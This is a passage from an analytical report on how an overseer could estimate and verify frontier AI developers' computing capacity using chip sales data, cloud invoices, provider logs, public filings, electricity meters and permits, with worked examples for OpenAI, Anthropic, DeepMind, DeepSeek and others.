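The evidence is better for CoreWeave, which publishes its power capacity and has sometimes published its chip count. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or 1,472 W per chip, close to the 1,453 W that Epoch AI calculates from server specifications. Because the two figures agree, Epoch AI converted CoreWeave's later power figures into chip counts, then checked the estimated fleet against revenue. At assumed rental prices and 80% utilization (here the share of time rented out), that fleet would have earned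 $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The rental prices are round numbers, so a match this close is partly luck, but revenue would clearly not have matched if the real fleet were half or twice the estimated size. An overseer with better data could run the same check of chips, power and revenue on a single provider.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e, more than half of it that year. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three owners at that date, in millions of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

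| Owner | Owned | Running | Share running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 (4.25 to 5.85) | 3.42 (2.62 to 4.55) | 69% |
| Meta | 2.31 (1.87 to 2.84) | 1.72 (1.31 to 2.29) | 74% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.87) | 0.78 (0.76 to 0.81) | 92% |

Google's interval for chips owned is 1.6 million H100e wide, enough for about 95 clusters of 16,700 H100s. The errors in different companies' estimates are also connected, because if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI assumes, all of Nvidia's customers probably own more than the table shows. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that it may therefore be clear which of two companies has more chips even when their intervals overlap.

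Bookkeeping can also introduce errors. Until April 2026, the owners data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Comparing the sum across owners with total sales is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

Epoch AI's data on chip owners is of little use for estimating OpenAI's or Anthropic's hardware, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners who aren't identified in the data, which limits how far anyone can use sales figures to rule out a hidden site.

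These totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, equal to more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

### Chips delivered but not yet running

Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver the hardware, and the first recipient may be a server maker. The chips then have to be installed in servers, shipped to a data center, and held until power and cooling are available. Epoch AI puts this deployment lag at half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter, but says detailed evidence is lacking.

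A lag of this length leaves about 30% of Google's chips idle because the fleet was growing so fast. Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later, an average growth rate of 38% a quarter. If every chip took one quarter to install, the chips running at the end of 2025 would be the ones Google owned at the end of September. At steady growth, that is 1 ÷ 1.38, or 72% of the total. A lag of half a quarter gives 85%, and two quarters gives 52%. Epoch AI's model gives 69%, with a 90% interval of 55 to 88%. If the fleet had grown by only 50% over the year, a one-quarter lag would have left 10% of it idle.

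Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* applies the same reasoning to the world total and estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold are running.

Actual lags between delivery and use vary a lot. CoreWeave used to take about three months after delivery to start earning money from a chip, but by late 2025 it was installing tens of thousands of Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a finished building. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months. If some chips go into service at once and others sit in storage for a year, applying the average lag to all of them can give the wrong number of chips in operation.

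An overseer checking one company shouldn't need to assume a lag at all, because a full ledger lists the chips that aren't yet installed and an inspector can visit the warehouse. The comparison with the sales records is then:

Chips that should be running = chips delivered − chips in transit or storage − chips resold − chips retired

The developer in the specimen ledger declared 14,000 GB200s, with 10,000 in use and 4,000 in a warehouse. Suppose the seller's invoices show 16,000 delivered, with no resales or retirements. The missing 2,000 chips are equivalent to about 5,060 H100e, and at 35% utilization they could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. They might still be at the server maker, so the overseer should ask for the maker's shipping list before drawing a conclusion.

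### The DeepSeek-V3 declaration

In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek stated that training its model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same 8-bit speed but slower connections between chips. The main run took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, and later stages of training took the rest. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the whole job would have taken about 57 days.

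The main run trained a model with 37 billion active parameters (N) on 14.8 trillion tokens (D), which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D. To finish in the declared 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to average about 343 trillion FLOP per second, which is 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak or 35% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so 17% is rather low, but it is believable for chips with slow connections. If DeepSeek had left out a large part of the run's hours, the calculated utilization would have been suspiciously high, so the declared figure looks sound.

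At the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the training cost $5.6 million. The report said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories treated it as the cost of developing the model. Buying the 2,048 H800 chips would have cost much more, between $51 million and $72 million at Epoch AI's assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each.

DeepSeek also had many more chips. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, a much slower chip for the Chinese market. Since an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, this comes to 24,500 H100e, or 215 million H100e-hours in a year. Training V3 would have used 1.3% of that. The estimate is uncertain, and DeepSeek shared hardware with its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer. Even if the true number was half as large, the declared training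 would have used less than 3% of a year's capacity.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The paper reported a further 147,000 H800-hours for R1 and disclosed that the company had used older A100 chips in preparatory work. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which the US did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* likewise attributes DeepSeek's models to American chips sold legally before the US tightened its restrictions. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to have also trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, which do not appear in its model cards or technical reports.

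None of this contradicts the 2.788 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3. That figure could be exact whatever DeepSeek did with the rest of its chips.

### Resale, false end users and chip registries

A genuine invoice may not name the company that ends up with the chips. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from chips smuggled into China despite US export controls.

In 2026, US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025. In another case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it.

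Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations of chip smuggling through 2025 and gets about 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of that comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which are unproven. To estimate the true total, Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of smuggling becomes public. It chose a range of 10 to 80% with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Combining the two gave a middle estimate of 660,000 H100e, about 3% of all the capacity sold worldwide, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

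In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, but Epoch AI used part of their method, so the agreement adds little confidence.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries sometimes classify the same goods differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. Investigators can use it to decide which route to examine, but not to identify a buyer.

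An overseer checking a declaration will have difficulty tracing chips bought through an affiliate or a reseller, since the developer's name won't be on the first invoice. A registry of serial numbers would help. The seller would enter each chip when it left the factory, and every later owner would have to report its location, resale or retirement. The overseer could then list all the chips registered to a company and its affiliates and compare them with the declared sites, much as the reports on Megaspeed compared imports with equipment on site.

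Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company lists 14,000 chips at its sites but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (13/14)^50, or about 97%. If only 140 chips were gone, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance.

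Location checks could cover the time between inspections. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 km from the server. This is precise enough to detect that a chip has left the country, but not a move to the building next door. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't answer, so the overseer would have to treat a long silence as a reason to visit.

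A registry started today would have to add the millions of chips already in use, whose owners may not have kept good records. It would also list a rented chip under the cloud company's name. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese customers use American chips without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which requires sellers to verify who their customers are.

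## Using cloud bills and provider logs to estimate rented computing

The chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent appear in sales records under the cloud companies' names. A cloud company's invoice connects those chips to the developer. If the invoice lists chip type, hours and price, an overseer can compare the hours directly with the developer's declaration. Outsiders usually have only a yearly total from a news report or financial filing and must estimate the rest.

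### From a yearly bill to a number of chips

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI first estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year, because a yearly total reflects the average fleet and OpenAI's fleet was growing quickly. It then divides by the price of computing:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

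If OpenAI's spending grew at a steady percentage rate through 2025, matching the rise between the two yearly totals, it would have risen from $10.2 billion a year at the start of the year to about $24.5 billion a year at the end. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the year-end rate would pay for about 1.64 million H100e. Epoch AI's spending model, which allows for a range of prices and growth patterns, has the same middle estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

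The estimate of 1.74 million H100e (1.25 to 2.19 million) comes from a separate model based on power. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power, and it divides each year's added power among Nvidia's chips according to what Nvidia was selling at the time.

The two models differ by 6% for the end of 2025. For the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model 384,000, so the close match a year later is probably partly luck. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its power for particular dates, whereas the spending model requires extra assumptions to turn a yearly total into an estimate for a given date.

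### Price, growth and other services

The price per hour is a large source of error. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so its 2025 bill combined prices agreed in different years. At its year-end spending rate of $24.5 billion a year, a price of $1.30 an hour gives 2.15 million H100e, while $2.00 gives 1.40 million. The price also depends on the type of chip. In August 2025, an H200 cost $1.60 an hour and an H100 cost $1.30, although both have the same peak speed. The H200 has more memory, which a count in H100e ignores.

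Short contracts can cost far more than long ones. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of short-term computing contributed to an operating loss that quarter. If the short-term part cost $3.28 per H100e-hour, the early September price on the trading platform Ornn, and the rest cost $1.30, the bill would have paid for about 2.4 million H100e. An overseer who applied $1.30 to the whole bill would get 3.4 million, about a million too many, and might search for the nonexistent difference.

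Some contracts cost even more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are GB200s, as Epoch AI's capacity estimate implies, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour.

Growth in spending during the year causes a separate error. If OpenAI had spent its $16.3 billion evenly over 2025, the same price of $1.70 an hour would give 1.09 million H100e at year end instead of 1.64 million. Epoch AI faced this problem when it estimated Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024. Depending on the growth curve, Anthropic could have been spending between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year by then. Epoch AI's middle estimate was $3.58 billion, which at $1.95 an hour gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Monthly invoices would remove most of this uncertainty.

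Cloud bills also cover storage, ordinary processors and other services. If these made up a tenth of OpenAI's bill, the spending model should count 164,000 fewer H100e. Payments to a cloud company can also include things other than cloud services, such as a share of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts that show close to half of its $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft. That is about as much as OpenAI's entire reported cloud bill, even though OpenAI had other suppliers. An overseer should therefore count only the charges for AI chips.

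The spending model's 90% interval is 1.27 million H100 equivalents wide, enough for 76 clusters that could each complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Most of this uncertainty comes from not having the invoices.

### Why Anthropic's bill and power disagree

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. But OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of data center capacity at the end of that year, about 75% of OpenAI's. If the two companies paid similar prices for similar chips, these percentages should be much closer.

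Late growth could explain the gap, because Anthropic's 2025 total would then understate its year-end fleet. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public and its November amendment allow a rough check. The company's computing and infrastructure expense was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months. If the reported $6.8 billion used the same definition, the fourth quarter cost about $2.4 billion. The first quarter of 2026 cost about $3.3 billion, so Anthropic was probably spending around $11.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. That is 47% of OpenAI's estimated rate, so late growth explains only a small part of the gap.

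Cheaper chips could explain more. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's year-end capacity at 1.19 million H100e. Renting that for $11.5 billion a year would mean paying about $1.10 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI's 1.74 million. A discount of about 30% is believable because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the newest TPU costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed, though Google and Amazon may not pass all their savings on to customers.

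Anthropic's chips do less computation per watt than OpenAI's. Epoch AI assumes 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt for Trainium2 and 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. On these assumptions, Anthropic has 75% as much power as OpenAI but 68% as much computing capacity.

The known accounting difference makes the mismatch worse. Anthropic's bill includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, while OpenAI's bill leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud companies' chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing. Excluding them would reduce Anthropic's spending to about 38% of OpenAI's. There may be other differences, because the $6.8 billion may not be a sum of actual invoices. In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI adds a reported $4.1 billion for training to $2.7 billion for inference, which it calculated from a reported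 profit margin.

The memo could be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor to its own investors. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's power is 1.0 to 1.9 GW, and the low end would be only 53% of OpenAI's. However, Amazon's data centers suggest that Anthropic's fleet was large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at two Trainium sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, besides the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. Cheaper chips therefore probably explain much of the gap, and the memo's figure may also be too high.

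Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic is 840,000 to 1.72 million H100e. If Anthropic paid the same $1.60 rate as OpenAI, its spending would imply only 820,000 H100e. An overseer could resolve most of the disagreement between these estimates by reading the chip types and unit prices on the invoices.

### What an invoice leaves out

Even an itemized invoice may not show whether the customer used the chips. Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Under the Google and Amazon agreements, it generally has to make up any shortfall (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). In Anthropic's amended IPO filing, the minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The agreements last until 2033 or later,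 and Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

The invoice for the cloud site in the specimen ledger would show 43.2 million chip-hours even if the developer had left every chip switched off, so it can't confirm the 3.0 million hours the developer declared as idle or under repair. At 35% utilization, those hours would be enough for 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training.

An invoice also leaves out chips that a partner uses for its own business. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's high estimate for that capacity is a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. Under terms renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue. These chips may now appear in neither OpenAI's bills nor its revenue, so the overseer would have to ask Microsoft about them.

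Bank transfers are a poor substitute for invoices because companies can cancel debts against one another. Zinner describes $6.2 billion that Amazon lent Anthropic, which Amazon can recover by reducing payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Cloud customers can make similar arrangements, so the overseer should use the charges before any such deductions.

Cloud invoices may become less useful as developers lease equipment. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has started leasing its own data center capacity under a program called Anthropic Direct, with $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. Its partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. A lease should identify the equipment, but rent for a whole cluster doesn't have to depend on how many hours the chips run. If Anthropic controls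 the software that assigns work to those chips, it may hold the only detailed usage logs.

### What the provider's own logs could add

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was an early proposal to use cloud companies' records for oversight. The companies would verify the identity of large customers and report those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim recommended a threshold based on total operations, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours to operations.

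Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024, arguing that cloud companies could probably estimate a job's total computation and tell whether it was large-scale training or inference, mostly from data they already have. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists the data such a scheme would use. The table gives this list and adds how each kind of data could help check a declaration.

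| Data | Who has it | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips requested and length of use | The provider, which needs it to reserve them | Checks the ledger's chip-hours |
| Energy use | The provider, for monitoring equipment | Tests whether "idle" chips were really idle |
| Network traffic between servers and in and out of the cluster | The provider, for monitoring equipment | Helps identify the kind of work |
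| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers | Replaces an assumed utilization with a measured one |
| Code, training data and model settings | The customer | Shows exactly what the job did |

The energy log could help check whether the 3.0 million idle hours in the specimen were really idle. A busy AI server draws far more power than an idle one, so high readings during those hours would contradict the declaration. The overseer should ask for readings from each server or rack, because an average for the whole site could hide a few hundred busy machines among thousands of idle ones.

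Even an honest provider may have no activity logs when a customer rents whole servers and controls all the software on them. Before the period begins, the overseer should find out which logs the provider keeps, because missing readings can't be reconstructed later.

A developer may have several cloud accounts, because teams, subsidiaries and contractors can each open one, and the person who prepares the declaration may not know about all of them. The overseer should ask each provider for every account linked to the developer or its affiliates, then compare that list with the accounts the developer declared. This could also reveal an account that a small group inside the company left out of the declaration, since the group couldn't remove it from the provider's customer list.

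This use of customer identification goes beyond Egan and Heim's original proposal, which was for overseeing the development of powerful models and excluded large-scale inference. A law that followed their draft closely might therefore miss undeclared inference. Avellar and Grunewald compare operations with billed hours, which comes closer to checking a declaration.

When a developer spreads its work over several providers, the overseer needs their pooled records to calculate the total.

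### Laboratories that receive no bill

Google DeepMind gets its computing from Google, so no cloud invoice can reveal its total. Epoch AI starts with the 3.42 million H100e that it estimates Google had running at the end of 2025 and works out DeepMind's share:

DeepMind's share = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Here *c* is the part of Google's AI computing that goes to its cloud business, *a* is DeepMind's share of that part, and *b* is its share of the rest. Google's finance chief said the cloud business used about half of the company's AI computing in 2025. Some of that half counts as DeepMind's because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini, which DeepMind develops. Epoch AI uses middle values of 50% for *c*, 35% for *a* and 57% for *b*, which give DeepMind 46% of the total, or 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

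DeepMind's share of Google's fleet is the largest source of uncertainty. If the fleet is 3.42 million H100e, plausible shares of 32 to 67% give DeepMind between 1.1 and 2.3 million H100e. If the share is 46%, plausible fleet sizes give it between 1.2 and 2.1 million. It's also unclear whether "half" in the finance chief's statement refers to power, money or computing capacity.

Other evidence provides only a loose check. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing. If half of the total goes to the cloud business, DeepMind's training and Gemini's consumer use would leave little for Google's other internal uses. Google's parent, Alphabet, also reported 2025 costs of $16.8 billion for "Alphabet-level activities". These are mainly AI research, but the figure includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI takes it as weak evidence that DeepMind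 used on the order of 1 million H100e for research and development.

Estimating Meta Superintelligence Labs' computing presents a similar problem. Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, and it doesn't publish the laboratory's share of the chips. Epoch AI uses a middle estimate of 52%, with a range of 33 to 81%, based partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast. This gives the laboratory 892,000 H100e of Meta's own chips. Including rented chips, Epoch AI estimates a total of 996,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

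The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e.

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's fleet and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's fleet and a guessed share |
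| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 | Company statements about two sites |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because Epoch AI could assume that the laboratory used all the computing capacity at its two main sites. That assumption became false in May 2026, when SpaceX began renting some of it to Anthropic.

An overseer checking a laboratory like DeepMind should ask the parent company to account for all the chips it runs. The chips assigned to the laboratory, outside customers and every other division should add up to the total. Outside customers' invoices can confirm part of it. The overseer can also ask other divisions to confirm their shares without first showing them the laboratory's figures. If someone had charged a hidden project to the advertising division, its managers might notice that they were paying for chips they never received.

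### What public filings disclose

Public companies must publish financial information, which can reveal something about their customers. In its annual report for the year ending in January 2026, Nvidia mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often report customers that bring in more than 10% of revenue, but Nvidia's wording doesn't establish that OpenAI passed that level, so researchers can't use it to correct an estimate of OpenAI's fleet.

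CoreWeave's reports allow a tighter calculation for Meta. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of its roughly $2 billion in revenue. No other customer provided more than 10%. Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was therefore paying at most about $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year. At Epoch AI's middle price for Meta of $1.34 per H100e-hour, Meta could rent no more than about 68,000 H100e for that amount.

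Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Without a unit price, this figure is a weak guide to capacity. It could pay for 1.3 million H100e at $1.30 an hour each, or 380,000 at the $4.50 that Google appears to be paying SpaceX. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so multiplying the monthly price by the full term would overstate what Anthropic must pay.

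Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on October 26, 2026. Its figures for past expenses are the most useful part for checking a declaration. The original filing lists $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and the first amendment, filed on November 2, lists $9.86 billion for the third quarter. Downing (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the first-half spending went to research and development.

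The much larger figures for future commitments cover capacity that may not exist yet. Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of September 30 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Leases can also begin long after a company signs them. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June 30 (*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

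Past expenses can help an overseer find a provider that is missing from the developer's declaration. The overseer adds up the invoices from every declared provider, adjusts for prepayments, leases and services other than chips, and compares the total with the computing expense in the developer's accounts. If the expense in the accounts is higher, the developer should be able to name the provider that was paid the difference.

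The totals would have to match very closely to rule out a large training run. One percent of Anthropic's third-quarter expense is $99 million, which buys enough H100-hours for 0.75 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the price. An ordinary bookkeeping difference could be that large, so the overseer should trace individual invoices as well as compare the totals.

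## Using electricity meters, permits and generator records

Every AI chip uses electricity, whether the developer owns or rents it. Utilities bill by the meter, so they have good reason to measure that electricity accurately. For a laboratory that receives no cloud invoice, such as Google DeepMind, electricity readings are among the few outside records of how much equipment was running at a site.

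### What the meter records

A billing meter at a large site records the energy used in each interval, often 15 minutes long. The highest interval gives the peak demand in MW, and the sum of all the intervals gives the total energy in MWh. Meters for large customers are typically accurate to within 0.2 or 0.5%. The transformers that reduce the current to a level the meter can handle add a few tenths of a percent of error, so 0.5% is a reasonable allowance for the whole installation.

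Peak power draw puts an upper limit on how much equipment ran at once, while total electricity use indicates how much it ran over the period. Fifteen-minute readings average out the rapid swings in power that training causes, so they are of limited use for telling training from inference.

The overseer first has to match meters to buildings. Yglesias (2026), in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, notes that the US government doesn't really treat "data center" as a regulatory category, and that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has several buildings, some far apart. A site may therefore have several meters, and tenants may share a meter. The overseer should ask the utility for every account at the declared addresses, including those in the names of affiliates and landlords.

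### From megawatt-hours to chip-hours

The conversion has four steps:

1. Add any electricity generated on site and subtract what other tenants used.
2. Divide by the average PUE to get the energy used by IT equipment.
3. Divide by the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network, to get chip-hours.
4. Multiply by the chip's H100e rating if the site doesn't use H100s.

Suppose a site with a 100 MW grid connection used 151,200 MWh in 90 days, an average of 70 MW. It has one tenant, no generation of its own and only H100s. At a PUE of 1.14, the IT equipment used about 132,600 MWh. At 1,453 W per chip, that is enough for 91.3 million H100-hours, or 42,300 chips running the whole time. At 35% utilization, those chips could perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

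The table shows how changing one assumption affects that result. The two PUE figures come from Epoch AI, which cites an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more and Google's 2025 average of 1.09. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) reports that Epoch AI assumed a 70% power draw for H100s answering chatbot queries. The table applies that assumption to all the IT equipment.

| Change | Result, millions of H100e-hours |
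|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| The meter is wrong by 0.5% | 90.8 to 91.7 |
| PUE is 1.09 | 95.5 |
| PUE is 1.44 | 72.3 |
| Another tenant used 10% of the electricity | 82.2 |
| The chips are Trainium2s | 100 |
| The chips are GB200s | 160 |
| The equipment drew 70% of its rated power | 130 |

A 10^26 FLOP run takes 40.1 million H100-hours. The meter's own error amounts to about 1% of that, but mistaking GB200s for H100s would hide enough capacity for 1.7 such runs.

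Peak demand sets a second limit. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 100 MW connection can supply 71.4 MW of IT power, enough for about 49,200 H100s at their rated maximum. Over 90 days, that many chips can run for at most 106 million chip-hours. The 130 million chip-hours in the last row are therefore possible only if the operator installed more chips than the connection could run at full power.

The overseer can get the chip type from the ledger and check it against sales invoices. To work out the PUE, it can use the meters that the operator usually has between the cooling system and the servers. The operator controls those readings, but the readings from all its internal meters should add up to nearly the total on the utility's meter. The PUE should cover the same months as the electricity reading, because cooling takes more power in summer.

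### Idle chips and extra chips

Idle chips use electricity too. If the overseer knows how many chips the site has, the number of hours they were busy is:

Busy chip-hours = (IT energy − installed chip-hours × idle power) ÷ (busy power − idle power)

Suppose the 100 MW site has 49,000 H100s, each drawing 0.4 kW when idle, including its share of the server. If a busy chip draws the full 1.453 kW, the chips were busy for 85.7 million chip-hours and idle for 20.1 million. If a busy chip draws only 1.25 kW, they were busy practically all the time. Lowering the assumed draw by 0.2 kW therefore adds about 20 million busy chip-hours, enough to perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization. It would be better to measure the draw than to assume it. The operator could run a known job on a known number of chips for an hour, then leave the same chips idle for an hour, while the overseer reads the meter.

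The overseer can also predict the meter reading from the declaration. The rented site in the specimen ledger has 20,000 H100s, with 40.2 million hours in use and 3.0 million idle or under repair. With the same power figures and a PUE of 1.14, the meter should show 68.0 GWh for the quarter. If the chips were really doing undeclared work during those 3.0 million hours, it would show 71.6 GWh. But an honest declaration would produce almost the same reading, 71.5 GWh, if the PUE were 1.20. The overseer would have to know the PUE to within a few percent to tell these cases apart.

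Extra chips are easier to detect. The 20,000 H100s at that site can draw at most 29.1 MW of IT power, or 40.7 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. If the meter recorded a peak of 50 MW, the site would have at least 6.6 MW of unexplained IT power, enough for 4,600 more H100s. This calculation already assumes an inefficient building and every declared chip running at full power, so the developer would have to attribute the difference to other equipment or another tenant.

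### Connection requests, permits and tax agreements

Before a large data center uses much electricity, its operator creates a record by asking a utility for a grid connection and giving the peak demand it expects. Maksimov, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that this figure lets the utility build enough equipment but doesn't describe how the site will use power. The data center may also never be built. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes special electricity rates and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. A company can also ask several utilities for power when it will build only one data center, so adding up requests can count the same project more than once.

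A substation's rating gives an upper limit on the supply, but the rating often includes spare equipment. A site that needs 100 MW might have three transformers rated at about 60 MW each, so that it can keep running if one fails. Their ratings would add up to about 180 MW.

Air permits are often more detailed. Data centers normally need them because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and gas turbines need them too. According to Epoch AI, a permit document gives at least the number of backup generators and the capacity of each, and the application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. An application for 40 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a site of up to 120 MW.

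That figure is too high if some of the generators are spares or if the operator never builds everything in its plan. It can also be far too low, because some operators back up only part of the site, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. A company can pause a training run during a power cut and resume from a saved copy, so it may decide that only the cooling, storage and customer services need backup. Generator capacity is therefore a poor upper limit on computing capacity, and the overseer should check it against the grid connection.

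Tax agreements can provide another rough estimate of a data center's IT power, because they often state how much a company plans to invest. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs $38 billion per GW of IT power, with $12 billion for construction and $26 billion for servers and networks. A promised investment of $3 billion would correspond to 79 MW of IT power if it covers everything, or 250 MW if it covers only construction. The overseer therefore needs to check how the agreement defines investment before using the number.

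### Electricity that doesn't pass through the utility's meter

Some data centers now have their own power plants, often because a grid connection would take too long. If a 20 MW generator ran throughout the 90 days at the 100 MW site, the utility's meter reading would leave out 43,200 MWh. That is enough for 26 million H100-hours, or 65% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

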